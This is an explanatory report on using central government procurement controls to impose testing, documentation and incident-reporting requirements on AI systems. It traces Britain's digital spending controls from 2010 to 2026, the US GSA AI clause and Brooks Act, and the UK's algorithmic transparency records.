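# Central procurement controls as a lever for safety requirements on government AI

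## How governments approve and buy AI systems

Public procurement is how government bodies buy goods and services, from school meals to cloud computing, from outside suppliers. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it accounts for almost a third of government spending and about 13% of GDP, according to FitzGerald and Macdonald in *Public Contracting for Social Outcomes*. Governments get much of their AI this way. The law professor David Rubenstein argued in The Regulatory Review's *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI* (2022) that governments' demand for AI far exceeds what their own staff can build, so outside firms will supply many if not most of the systems.

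The department that needs a system usually chooses it and pays for it. Some governments add a central purchasing control, which is any rule that requires a body outside the department to approve the purchase, authorise the product or set the contract terms. Governments created most of these controls to save money or protect data. A newer question is whether they can also make suppliers and departments test AI systems, document them and report incidents. The answer depends a good deal on when the central body becomes involved.

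### One purchase, from business case to renewal

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) administers the British state pension and a range of benefits for around 20 million people, many of whom phone the department. Its contract for the software that routes those calls was due to expire, so DWP asked suppliers what they could offer now and what was coming. The replacement is roughly a voice chatbot. Callers explain in their own words why they are calling, and the system passes them to a member of staff or to what DWP calls "personalised call deflection and/or self-service offerings", so some callers will not reach a person.

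Before a department goes to market, its officials write a business case, a document setting out the problem, the options, the cost and the expected benefit. The UK Government covers AI business cases in its AI Playbook, the official guidance for departments. At this stage a central body can require spending approval, a yes-or-no decision on the department's planned spending, usually above a set threshold. Britain required this for digital projects from 2010 until April 2026. The department has not yet committed to a supplier, so it can still change the plan cheaply. But there is also no chosen product to inspect, so the central body can ask little more than whether the department intends to test the system. A looser arrangement is assurance, a review of a project's risks and its compliance with standards, which may or may not determine whether the money is released.

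Thresholds also depend on estimates, which can change. In June 2025, DWP's early notice to the market, *Conversational Platform* (2025), put the value at £9 million before tax. Seven months later, the department was inviting bids for a contract worth up to £23.4 million, as Horton's *DWP goes shopping for AI to handle benefit calls* (2026) reported. The £19.5 million in HTN's *DWP posts £19.5 million tender for conversational AI* (2026) looks like the same sum without 20% VAT. The pre-tax estimate therefore more than doubled, though the scope may have grown too. A threshold between £9 million and £19.5 million would have applied to the purchase in January but not in June.

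The department then issues a tender, which sets out what it wants and how it will judge the bids. DWP opened its competition on 2 January 2026 with *Conversational AI Platform* (2026). HTN reported that bidders had to show that their system was hosted in Britain in a dedicated cloud environment and complied with the applicable policies and standards. The department must put all its requirements in writing by this stage. Rubenstein pointed out that officials in the United States must judge bids solely on the criteria in the published request, so a bidder cannot lose marks for skipping a test the request did not require.

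Product authorisation takes effect at the tender stage. An authorisation is a finding that a product meets a government standard, which departments can reuse instead of each inspecting the product again. The best-known example is FedRAMP, the United States' cloud authorisation programme. Cyber Essentials, a basic security scheme, is similar but less demanding. According to the UK Government's *The Digital, Data and Technology Playbook*, it is mandatory for new central government contracts that involve handling personal information.

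A department can also skip the open competition and buy from a central catalogue, a list of suppliers whose terms a central body has already agreed. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central buying agency, runs one for federal departments. American states share contracts in a similar way, with one state running the competition and others adopting the result. This saves time, but *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) warns that it can lock many governments into the same terms at once. Shared terms also make a catalogue useful for spreading a safety requirement, because one change at the centre reaches every buyer who uses the list.

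When the parties sign, the central instrument is the contract clause, standard wording that binds the supplier as a condition of sale. GSA introduced one for language models in October 2026. The firm that sells a call system may well license the underlying model from someone else, so these clauses often include a flowdown, which requires the main contractor to pass the clause on to its subcontractors. Where no central body sets the wording, safety terms tend to be thin. The Federation of American Scientists analysed more than a thousand state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while only 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

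The central body's involvement usually ends at launch, though the system keeps changing. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in city streets and public spaces, argues for contracts with rules on updates, periodic reviews and triggers for switching a system off, because a model is not a product that a supplier delivers once. Even a model that stays the same can go wrong when circumstances change. If Parliament changes the rules of a benefit, for example, callers will start asking questions that the software has not handled before.

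DWP's early notice listed the contract as running to March 2030, with a possible extension to March 2032. Renewal gives the buyer a second chance to add conditions, but it can also let in AI that no one has examined. The Federation of American Scientists found that governments now acquire AI features when they renew broader technology contracts.

### Testing, documenting and reporting incidents

Testing means checking how a system behaves before and after launch. Suppose a bidder shows DWP that its software understands 95% of callers in every age group. The software could still make different kinds of errors for different groups. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tool that predicts reoffending and errs equally often for black and white people, but tends to rate black people's risk too high and white people's too low. A call system would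 have the same fault if its mistakes sent younger callers to a person and older callers to a recorded message.

The supplier must test the model, since the department seldom sees inside it. The department must test the system on its own callers, and keep doing so. The UK Government's *AI Playbook Posters* tell officials to monitor drift (a system getting worse as real-world conditions move away from its training data), bias and, for generative AI, hallucinations. *Procuring trust*, a guide to AI contracts by the law firm Gowling WLG, offers a workable rule that the customer should carry the risk for data and fine-tuning that it controls, and the supplier for model design and updates.

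Documentation is a written record of what a system is for, what went into it and where it fails. A Wisconsin case shows what happens without one. The state's courts used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, when sentencing. A defendant named Loomis appealed to the state's highest court, objecting partly to the program's use of gender. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) note in *Procurement as Policy* that the courts could never establish how the software used gender. All the evidence suggested that the state had left that choice to the vendor.

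As an example of this duty, they cite a bill then before the California senate. It would have required contractors to keep a record of the data behind an AI product, including the data's purpose, sources and any demographic information, and to disclose how they look for bias. The department should also keep its own record of what it uses the system for and which decisions about people depend on it.

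Reporting incidents means telling someone with the power to act that a system has failed or changed for the worse. Under the GSA clause, a supplier must notify the government within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a law firm's alert from October 2026. This requirement can miss failures that harm people. If software misroutes a pensioner's call and the pensioner loses a week's money, that is an incident in the ordinary sense, but the supplier may not have violated the clause or even know about the failure. The pensioner will complain to the department, so the department also has a duty to report the failure to the supplier and to whichever central body or public register collects such reports.

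### How a purchasing condition differs from a law

A statute on AI testing would bind every firm within its scope, whereas a purchasing condition binds only the parties to the contract. Tillipman (2026) makes this limit central to her criticism of "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom gave officials 120 days to recommend new certifications for firms that want state contracts. Firms that never sell to the state can ignore the order. According to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), the order does not have the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-examine existing contracts.

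Procurement lets governments set requirements quickly. In 1840 President Martin Van Buren used an executive order to set a ten-hour working day on certain government contracts (Policy@Manchester, 2020). *Using public procurement to achieve social outcomes* (McCrudden, 2004) describes how popular such conditions were in nineteenth-century Europe and North America, above all for labour standards and unemployment. American administrative law still makes this route easier. Agencies must normally publish a draft rule and take public comments, but Mulligan and Bamberger note that the general requirement exempts matters relating to contracts. GSA did take two rounds of comments on its language-model clause, then put it into force before formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Until GSA codifies the clause, it can rescind it without formal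 rulemaking.

Regulation and purchasing conditions differ most in who enforces them. A regulator enforces a statute, and often the people it protects can go to court as well. The buyer enforces a purchasing condition, by withholding payment, suspending the system or ending the contract. Outsiders have little standing. In the United States, Mulligan and Bamberger write, generally only losing bidders can challenge a contracting decision. Newsom's order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the state. So if DWP's supplier broke a promise to test for bias, the affected claimants would mostly depend on DWP to act, and DWP would be weighing the breach against its own need to keep answering calls.

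### The argument for the lever

Mulligan and Bamberger supplied much of the argument's foundation, though they were criticizing how procurement makes policy, not recommending it as a tool. The people who design a machine-learning system choose its target, its training data and its balance between kinds of error, and each choice settles a question of policy. When a government buys such a system as it would any other equipment, the vendor settles those questions in private. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply the algorithm and details of how its developers had built it. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to treat these purchases as policymaking, with reasons, public input and help from central expert teams.

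Others concluded that governments should use purchasing to set policy, since purchasing decisions already shape it. Rubenstein (2021), in *Acquiring Ethical AI*, proposed requirements for every stage from planning to contract performance, and argued that the procurement system can constrain government AI in ways that other legal frameworks do not. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this is a mistake. He argues that the buyer has to discipline both the supplier and the government's own users while relying on standards that industry wrote and assessments that suppliers control. He would give the job to an independent authority.

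Stripped down, the case for central purchasing controls as a safety lever needs four things to be true:

1. The purchase passes through the control.
2. The controller can judge what it sees.
3. Refusal is a credible threat.
4. Suppliers would rather change the product than lose the sale.

Governments sometimes buy or use AI systems without passing the controls meant for them, deliberately or not. Zick and colleagues heard about several ways this happens from officials who had worked with AI purchasing checklists in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. One city had a vendor film parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood and analyse the footage with AI. Because the study covered a single square, its value fell below the threshold for the full process. Elsewhere, an agency bought welfare case-management software that turned out to use AI to prioritise cases, which nobody had considered when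 the purchase began. In Brazil, public bodies build most of their AI themselves, so purchasing rules don't apply to it. Even purchases that are subject to the rules take different routes. The most common federal route in the United States treats AI as ordinary commercial software, bought on commercial terms, as Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) describes.

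Zick and colleagues had a Harvard laboratory look for ways to satisfy a widely used checklist while defeating its purpose. Most of the tricks relied on reading the checklist narrowly. For example, a vendor could say that its algorithm was too complex to explain, and an official without training in machine learning would have no basis for pressing further. This lack of expertise is the best argument for central control, because one expert team can serve many departments that could never each hire their own. Some of the governments the researchers spoke to had such teams, but the teams had trouble getting agencies to ask for help and were handling only a few systems a year. In the United States the supply of competent buyers is shrinking. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, describes a workforce depleted by retirements, buyouts and layoffs.

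Refusing a purchase can disrupt the government's own services. The Department for Work and Pensions' old contract was expiring, and a central refusal at the wrong moment would have left it without a way to route its calls. A controller in that position can grant a waiver, which formally exempts a particular case from the rule. Suppliers know this, so the threat of refusal carries less weight. The threat weakens further when there are few alternatives, and Vanderbilt University's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* (2024) describes significant concentration in the chips, cloud computing and data on which AI depends.

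The effect of procurement requirements also depends on how suppliers respond. A small firm that depends on benefit agencies for its business will probably do as they ask. A large model developer with customers everywhere can more easily decline the business or build a separate version for government, and in either case its other customers see no change. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) takes the optimistic view that the Pentagon's contract requirements can become de facto rules well beyond the military. Newsom's order also treats procurement as a way to "shape market behavior", but the certifications it proposes are attestations, signed statements of compliance without outside inspection, which a firm can sign without changing its product.

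## Britain's digital spending controls, 2010 to 2026

For almost sixteen years, British government departments needed permission from the centre of government before they could commit money to a large computer project. The coalition government imposed the rule in June 2010, weeks after taking office, along with similar controls on property and advertising. It wanted to cut spending quickly, and Maude (2021), in *Review of the cross-cutting functions and the operation of spend controls*, recalled that people widely expected the controls to be temporary. Francis Maude had run them as Cabinet Office minister until 2015, so his account is partisan. The controls gave a central team of technologists a real veto over what departments bought, although nobody designed them with AI in mind. Enforcing AI testing through spending approval would need a similar veto.

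### What a department had to submit

For most of the period, the Government Digital Service (GDS), originally a unit of the Cabinet Office, held the veto, though ministers decided the hardest cases. A department submitted its business case with a spending forecast, and GDS could approve it, push for changes or refuse. Only projects above a certain value had to go through this process, and the threshold changed often.

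| When | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 2010 | £1 million for IT projects |
| March 2011 | £5 million for IT contracts |
| 2012–13 | £5 million, or £1 million for back-office systems |
| June 2013 | £0 for digital projects |
| July 2013 | £100,000 for digital projects, but still £0 for websites, apps and online transactions |
| 2018 | £100,000 for digital, £5 million for other technology |
| 2023 | £100,000 for digital, £1 million for other technology |
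| 2025 | £100,000 for public-facing services, £1 million for everything else |

The Cabinet Office presented the early increase in the approval threshold to £5 million as more freedom for departments, as The Register's *UK extends IT spending controls* (2011) reported. Controls on digital services became stricter, however, and for a few weeks in 2013 departments needed approval for any spending on a digital project, according to the Department of Health's *Spending controls* (2013). GDS then relaxed the rule, but the Department of Health's *New thresholds for digital spending controls* (2013) shows that departments still needed GDS's consent even to register a domain name.

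GDS also used the veto to set contract terms. In 2014 it announced that it would enforce "red lines" through the spending controls. Maude lists four: no IT contract worth more than £100 million over its life, no contract extensions, no hosting contract longer than two years, and no firm acting as both systems integrator and service provider to the same body. According to the Government Digital Service's *Red lines for IT procurement* (2014), a department that crossed a line faced closer scrutiny and might have to add terms such as a flexible exit or regular price comparisons. These rules did not concern safety, but they show that a central body can use spending approval to get conditions into suppliers' contracts.

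By 2025 the process was more elaborate. The Government Digital Service's *Digital and technology spend control version 6* required a department to get approval for its outline business case, then again before going to market, before awarding the contract, and at the start of each phase of development. The repeated checks were useful because an official reviewing the case just before the award could see which supplier had won and what it was offering.

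Departments entered each case in an online service, which rated it high, medium or low for risk and importance. GDS helped to judge every high-rated case and most medium ones, and left low-rated ones to the department. The reviewers then labelled the case "assure", "monitor" or "control", using "control" for spending that was novel, complex or contentious. GDS promised an answer within 28 calendar days of having all the information, but it paused the count whenever it had a question, so a department could wait much longer.

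An approval could carry conditions, such as an assessment of the service against government standards, and the department had to meet them before it could apply for its next approval. This gave the conditions some force, at least until the last approval point. A department whose case was rejected could often revise and resubmit it with a GDS adviser's help. The approvals that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT (2024)) published for spring 2024 include a £556,325 data platform for countering disinformation, labelled "monitor". Under the rules of the time, this meant the project fell short of some standards but could go ahead with an agreed plan to fix the shortfalls.

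### From single reviews to a pipeline

Reviewing projects one at a time took departments a lot of effort. In 2018 the Government Digital Service (GDS) switched to a pipeline, a rolling list of a department's planned technology spending over the next 15 to 18 months. GDS looked at the whole list and decided where to get involved, with what its *We're improving the digital and IT spend controls process* (2018) called "the backstop of a hard control" for projects that failed to meet standards.

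A year later, the Government Digital Service's *Spend controls* (2019) published departments' estimates of what the change had saved them. DWP and the business department each estimated that it had cut the staff cost of reviews by 60%, while the Ministry of Justice estimated about 27%. These are rough numbers from organisations that wanted the new system to succeed, but they suggest that the old one had wasted a lot of time. GDS also described a business department project on identity checks, which reviewers from both sides reshaped after its initial research because it needed help with service design and user research. Early review made those changes possible in a way that a yes or no at the end would not have.

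The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which ran the control for a few years before GDS took it back, set out the mature version in *Digital and technology spend controls (version 5)*. Each department sorted its own projects, its assurance board checked the sorting, and a joint review with senior central officials gave final approval. A minister decided every "control" case, whatever it cost. CDDO's advisers usually raised problems before a case reached the minister so that the department could fix them. Departments also had to list novel spending of any value. As late as July 2023, the examples of emerging technology were blockchain, including NFTs, and quantum computing, but not AI.

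In 2024 CDDO introduced "earned autonomy", under which ministers could let a department with capable reviewers approve its own low- and medium-risk spending. The centre already stayed out of low-risk cases, so in practice this changed only the medium-risk ones. CDDO's *Understanding the new Digital and Technology Spend controls* (2024) described the policy as a way to concentrate on high-risk cases. The Cabinet Office could withdraw these privileges, and its *Annexes A, B, C and D* gives compliance problems as one reason for reviewing them.

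The risk rating depended on the department's own answers to a set of questions, so a team that underestimated its AI tool's possible effects on people might avoid GDS review without breaking any rule. Reviewers also checked big projects against a list of strategic commitments. CDDO's *Digital and technology spend control version 6* (2025) added to that list a duty to publish records of certain algorithmic tools.

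### Savings that auditors struggled to follow

The controls owed their reputation to the savings credited to them. GDS reported that they had reduced IT spending by £1.3 billion over the five years to April 2016. The National Audit Office (NAO), which checks government spending on behalf of Parliament, repeated that figure in its 2017 report *Digital transformation in government*.

GDS calculated a saving by subtracting the forecast it eventually approved from the forecast in a department's original submission. If a department asked for £12 million and GDS approved £9 million, that counted as £3 million saved. A department that expected GDS to trim its request could ask for more, which would increase the reported saving without reducing what was spent. The National Audit Office pointed out in *The 2012-13 savings reported by the Efficiency and Reform Group* (2013) that the method measured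 cuts to planned spending, and that a department could spend the difference on something else unless its overall budget was also falling.

The evidence of savings looked strongest at the start. *NAO queries IT savings data* (Civil Service World, 2013) reports that auditors accepted £316 million of the £354 million that the Cabinet Office claimed from its IT savings initiatives for 2011–12. They also found signs that actual spending had fallen. Internal auditors found so many errors in a sample of the next year's claim that the Cabinet Office cut the whole figure by 25%.

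The National Audit Office's *The 2013-14 savings reported by the Efficiency and Reform Group* (2014) was harsher. It called the evidence "hard to follow" and found that GDS had often not followed its own method. In one contract, officials had left out the cost of supporting customised software for the option they chose, which overstated the saving. After correcting the errors, GDS claimed savings of £91 million. The original figure is unknown. Computer Weekly asked the NAO for it but did not get it (*NAO criticises GDS IT savings method*).

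The auditors judged that significant savings were likely even where the methods were weak. But they reviewed how the Cabinet Office calculated its numbers and did not test the departments' data, so the £1.3 billion is a total of estimates, some of them poor. The yearly figures in a Cabinet Office answer to Parliament were £365 million in 2012–13 (including some savings from redesigned services), then £91 million, £391 million and £339 million. A few large projects probably account for much of this variation. In 2012–13, for instance, part of the saving came from three projects that GDS had stopped or substantially changed.

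According to Public Sector Executive, the NAO found that requests of up to £1 million took 47% of the time GDS staff spent on the controls in 2015–16 but produced only 1% of the savings, or about £3.4 million of that year's £339 million. If the purpose of the controls is to save money, these figures are a strong reason to raise the threshold.

A spending threshold is much harder to set if the purpose is to prevent harm. Savings rise with the value of a contract, but the damage a system can do depends on which decisions it affects. A £200,000 tool that picks benefit claimants for fraud investigation could hurt far more people than a £20 million data centre. The auditors' findings on small purchases concerned only money, so they are of little use in deciding where to set a threshold for AI safety.

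### How departments got round the control

The simplest way to weaken the controls was to approach the Government Digital Service (GDS) late, and teams often did this unintentionally. *How to get through spend controls for policy makers* (GDS, 2014) criticised teams for treating "early engagement" as a way to speed up a request they were about to make. Some had already chosen the technology when they asked GDS for its opinion. By then, the paper said, a team had little chance to change what it had done. GDS's formal right of refusal was less useful at that stage, because using it meant throwing away months of work.

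The evidence that departments split contracts to stay under the spending threshold is indirect. An older Cabinet Office rulebook applied the £1 million technology threshold to a request together with all its sub-components, and gave the example of a website with separate contracts for hosting, security and support. The final rules required approval for a small request if the project's whole-life cost would exceed the threshold. Officials presumably wrote these rules because someone had split a purchase or because they expected it, but clear cases of a department splitting a digital contract have not become public in the way that other breaches have.

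The clearest breach involved the commercial spending control, a counterpart to the digital one. The Government Property Agency agreed a £6 million site-security contract before it had the Cabinet Office's approval, and the head of the NAO called the contract "irregular", according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office accounts qualified over GPA shortcomings*. The agency belonged to the Cabinet Office, and MPs asked how it had broken its own parent department's rules, as a Cabinet Office (2024) letter to them recounts. The department's top official told MPs that an error had left no time for the normal process. The department knew this and went ahead because of the savings at stake and the timetable, as Civil Service World's *GPA spending control failings* reported. The contract proceeded, and the penalty was an embarrassing note in the accounts.

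Departments were also slow to take up central products. GDS built Verify, a system for checking people's identity online, and expected the rest of government to use it. None of the nine departments due to adopt it by the end of 2016 did so, according to ITPro's *Spending watchdog questions GDS's digital transformation credentials*. Nine of the 12 services that did use it also offered people another way to sign in, with GDS's permission, which the NAO said undermined the business case. The NAO also noted that some people found Verify difficult to use, so departments may have had good reasons to avoid it. A central veto can stop a department from buying something, but it is a poor tool for persuading departments to use central products.

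The veto's strength also depended on who held it. The Register's *UK.gov depts in post-Mad Frankie Maude landgrab over IT spending controls* (2016) compared approvals in the last quarter of 2015, after Maude had left, with the same quarter a year earlier. DWP's approved IT spending doubled to £200 million, and the Ministry of Defence's rose from £6 million to £40 million. This comparison is weak evidence, since one large project can distort a department's quarterly total. The insiders quoted were more persuasive. One said that Maude used to fight other secretaries of state and that his "lightweight" successors couldn't. Another said that the people running the controls lacked technical knowledge and worked from tick lists, so more spending was getting through and the remaining challenges seemed arbitrary.

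Maude made the same argument from the other side, recalling the "gaming and diversionary tactics" with which departments resisted central direction. He thought departments listen to expert advice when they know the adviser can stop them. That is plausible, but the adviser can also be wrong. In 2013 GDS intervened in a new IT system for farm payments and made the department reset its plans. The project ended with a £40 million overspend and the prospect of heavy EU fines. The MP David Mowat called the arrangement "power without responsibility", because the Cabinet Office controlled the money while the department had to deliver the system.

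### The 2025 review and its approval rate

In November 2025 the government announced that it would abolish most of the controls. The Office for Value for Money, a small unit inside the Treasury, made the case for this in *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025). Between January and October 2025, GDS and its counterparts received about 2,400 digital cases and approved around 1,900 (79%) without conditions. They cleared 757 cases in a day or less.

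The review's worst example was HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, which was modernising its computer systems through eight linked programmes. These went through up to 40 approval and assurance points with the centre of government and needed consent from three ministers in other departments. One programme had to wait at least two months to award a contract after finishing negotiations with the supplier. The review said the new rules would cut the 40 points to two. Departments also kept old systems running while they waited for approval, and some suppliers charged more to cover the risk of a slow decision.

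The Office for Value for Money concluded that the digital control had become redundant. Departments now employed their own specialists, who checked a project before central specialists in the same field checked it again. The Office called this an unintended "double tick". It reached a similar conclusion about the control on expensive temporary staff, under which the Cabinet Office had approved all 246 requests it received in 2024.

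An approval rate can't show whether the controls had an effect. If departments knew that GDS would question a weak bid, they had a reason to fix it first or not send it, and the bids that arrived would mostly deserve approval. The Register (2013) reported an early NAO finding that the controls were encouraging departments to plan their IT budgets with more discipline and prepare "more feasible proposals for scrutiny". CDDO's advisers later made this part of the process by getting problems fixed before the formal decision.

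For routine purchases, the redundancy explanation is still the more convincing one. A reviewer probably adds little to a decision that takes less than a day, and by 2025 departments had far more expertise than in 2013. But the remaining 500 or so cases included conditional approvals, refusals and undecided cases. These are the cases in which a central reviewer might have changed something, and a count of clean approvals does not show whether any such changes were worthwhile.

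The control also helped build the departments' expertise. GDS expected each organisation to have an assurance function, and required any organisation that used the process to have a board that decided on spending. If finance directors funded assurance teams partly because GDS asked for them, some of the expertise could fade once GDS stops asking. Researchers could test this by comparing projects from before and after April 2026, or departments that had earned autonomy with those that had not. The first comparison will be difficult for smaller projects because the new system does not require departments to report them.

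### What replaced the controls

The digital control ended on 1 April 2026, along with most of the Cabinet Office's other spending controls, though the one on advertising and marketing remains (Cabinet Office, *CO Commercial Assurance*). The *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), sets out the replacement. Departments now design and run their own assurance. They must also keep a pipeline, visible to GDS and the Treasury, of technology projects that will cost more than £5 million over their whole life, excluding VAT. The pipeline must include cryptographic products whatever they cost.

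Departments enter only high-level information when they list a project, and GDS uses the list to decide where to offer help. Approval is a separate step, handled by the Treasury and required in only two situations. The first is when a project exceeds the department's delegated limit, the amount it can spend without asking. Before the change, the main departments' limits for day-to-day spending ranged from £15 million at the Treasury itself to £800 million at the Ministry of Defence, and the government said it would raise most of them. The second is when spending is novel, contentious or repercussive, meaning unusual for that department, likely to attract public criticism, or likely to set a costly precedent for the rest of the public sector.

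GDS warned in the playbook that delivery teams might take the end of the controls to mean they no longer needed any assurance. In the same document, GDS asks departments' reviewers to check that AI projects follow the principles in the government's AI Playbook, but it no longer has a general approval to withhold if they don't. The main remaining sanction is in the November 2025 review, which allows the Treasury to temporarily bring back some controls in a department that performs badly or fails to meet its obligations.

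### A £4 million AI triage tool

Suppose a department wants software that reads applications for emergency support and moves the urgent ones to the front of the queue. It will cost £4 million over five years, before VAT.

| | Until 31 March 2026 | From 1 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central record | Required | Not required below £5 million |
| Spending approval | Required at several stages | Department decides, unless the spending is unusual |
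| GDS's role | Reviews high-risk cases and most medium-risk ones | Helps if the department asks or GDS spots the project |
| If testing is weak | Reviewers can add a condition or reject the case | Department decides what to do |

Before April 2026 the tool would have needed approval whether or not the public used it directly, since £4 million exceeded both thresholds. The department would have entered the case and answered the risk questions, and a high rating would have brought GDS into the review. GDS could then have asked how often the software missed an urgent application, and required a trial on real cases before the project went further. With a low rating, or a medium one in a department with earned autonomy, the same tool could have gone through without GDS looking at it.

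Under the new rules the tool falls below the pipeline threshold and far below any main department's limit on day-to-day spending. The department's own reviewers should check it, but GDS may never hear of it. If the estimate rose to £6 million, the department would have to list the project but still wouldn't need approval. The same applies to much bigger systems. DWP's call-routing contract, at £19.5 million before tax, is large enough for the pipeline, but even before the limits went up DWP could approve £170 million of day-to-day spending on its own authority.

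The remaining rule covers unusual spending. *Getting approval to spend money on a service* (2026), the Government Digital Service's guidance for service teams, gives AI as its example of a novel proposal, but only where the department has no internal expertise. Because the test depends on the buyer's experience rather than the risk to the applicant, a department with a few data scientists could reasonably decide that the triage tool isn't novel, even though a missed application would have exactly the same consequences. The tool might still count as contentious if someone expects a row about it in Parliament or the press, which is more likely after something has gone wrong.

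The accounting officer, the senior official answerable to Parliament for the department's money, makes that judgement. According to HM Treasury's *Novel, contentious or repercussive spending*, the Treasury cannot delegate approval for this category, and auditors who find a wrong judgement can direct the department to seek approval retrospectively. Retrospective approval is a reasonable remedy for an accounting error, but it would come too late to help anyone whose application had sat at the bottom of the queue.

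### The Brooks Act in the United States

The United States had stricter controls for much longer. The Brooks Act of 1965 gave GSA authority over federal agencies' computer purchases, and agencies could buy above certain values only when GSA delegated that authority to them. Like the British controls, the law was mainly meant to control spending. Computers were then rare and very expensive, and agencies often bought one without checking whether another had spare capacity.

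Congress weakened the Brooks Act in the early 1980s by exempting military and intelligence computing that was critical to defence missions. This removed some of the most sensitive systems from GSA's control. Meanwhile computers became cheap, ordinary and quickly obsolete, and a process built for mainframes began to look unsuitable. *Computer Chaos*, a 1994 report by Senator William Cohen, argued that the government took so long to buy technology that it was often out of date on arrival, and that officials concentrated on the purchase and paid too little attention to whether the system did its job. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 repealed the Brooks Act, made agency heads responsible for their own technology, and required major agencies to appoint chief information officers. The White House budget office kept general oversight.

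Critics of GSA's controls complained of delay, duplicated review and blurred responsibility, much as critics in Britain did thirty years later. A statute gave GSA its authority, so removing it took an act of Congress. Britain's controls rested instead on the Treasury's power to decide how much departments could spend without its approval, and ministers could end them by changing the guidance.

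## Algorithm records as a condition of spending approval in Britain

In February 2025, fourteen months before Britain's digital spending controls ended, the government used them to support a duty to document algorithms. Departments seeking approval for a high-risk project had to explain how they would publish a record of any algorithm that influenced decisions about the public or dealt with people directly. For each tool, a public body fills in a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) and publishes it on GOV.UK, the government's website. Departments have since published many records, though the spending controls probably contributed little to this.

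### What a record contains

A record has two tiers. The first, for ordinary readers, gives the tool's name, a couple of sentences on what it does and why, a web link and a team email address. The second, for journalists, campaigners and other officials, covers who is accountable for the tool, which firm supplied it, what it replaced, how its output feeds into a decision, how people can appeal, which models and data it uses, and what could go wrong.

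According to the official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. Getting the information can be harder if a supplier holds it. The guidance suggests asking the supplier and, if it worries about its intellectual property, going through the questions with it to show how general they are. This relies on the supplier's cooperation, so a department that wants a right to the details has to put it in the contract.

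One published record covers the MOT Risk Rating tool. Private garages carry out the MOT, the yearly roadworthiness test for older cars in Britain. According to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the tool looks for signs that a garage may be breaking the testing rules, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency uses the result to decide which garages to visit first. An inspector still makes the visit, but the score influences which garages are inspected, and the standard is meant to make that sort of influence public.

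The guidance also has a complete worked example, about an invented council that uses software to allocate roughly 3,000 secondary school places a year. The supplier regularly checks that the model runs without errors and meets its objectives. The council measures whether a child's chance of getting a preferred school depends on sex or religion, and reconfigures the model if the score falls below 0.85. It also counts how often staff override an allocation and how many appeals succeed. A real record this detailed would be useful, but departments don't have to match it, because under the guidance they choose their own performance measures.

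### Which tools and bodies need one

The duty applies to tools of any price that significantly influence a decision affecting the public or interact with the public directly. The £4 million triage tool would therefore need a record, even though it costs too little to enter GDS's pipeline. DWP's call-routing system would need one too, because callers talk to it.

Whether a tool needs a record depends on how an organisation uses it. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), software that turns handwriting into text needs no record when officials use it to archive old documents. It probably needs one when they use it to read application forms, since it might misread some people's handwriting and hurt their chances. A tool that summarises the public's responses to a consultation is in scope even though humans read the summaries,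 but no record is needed when a civil servant uses Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting.

Government departments must publish algorithm records, and so must arm's-length bodies (agencies that operate at some distance from ministers) that serve or regularly deal with the public. Councils and police forces can publish voluntarily. DSIT's *Response* to a freedom of information request lists only two police records, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley and one from West Midlands.

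To apply the exemptions, officials imagine that someone has requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act, then publish whatever they would have released. They usually withhold information by making a field vaguer or marking it exempt, for instance where details would help people cheat a fraud check. A department publishes nothing only if it would refuse to confirm that the tool exists. The policy warns departments against applying the commercial exemption too broadly, on the grounds that a firm selling tools for use on the public should accept this much openness, and it tells buyers to make that clear when they invite bids.

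### Counting the records

The Cabinet Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) announced a voluntary pilot in November 2021. As the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) explained, the government made the standard mandatory for departments on 6 February 2024 and a month later opened a new online repository built to hold many more records. The repository filled slowly.

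| Date | Records published |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 6 |
| Early February 2025 | Somewhere between 35 and 59 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| Spring 2026 | 125 |
| June 2026 | 155 |
| November 2026 | 155 |

The first two figures are inferences. GDS counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, which leaves about six from more than two years of mostly voluntary use. PublicTechnology reported in February 2025 that departments and agencies had published almost 30 records in two months. The figure of 125 comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, and the 155 from GOV.UK's index of pages by *Document type*. The total may include systems no longer in use, because when a body retires a tool it marks the record "Retired" and leaves it online.

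### Did the spending condition produce the records?

The spending condition can't have produced the first burst of algorithm records, because the records came first. DSIT (2024) announced a batch of them on 17 December 2024, including a Treasury tool for sorting correspondence and an AI lesson assistant for teachers. The condition, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), is dated 7 February 2025. Departments might have seen it coming, but the unfinished rules on exemptions are a simpler explanation for why so few records appeared for most of 2024. The government published those rules on the same day as the batch, and officials may well have been unwilling to put details of their systems online before they knew what they could leave out.

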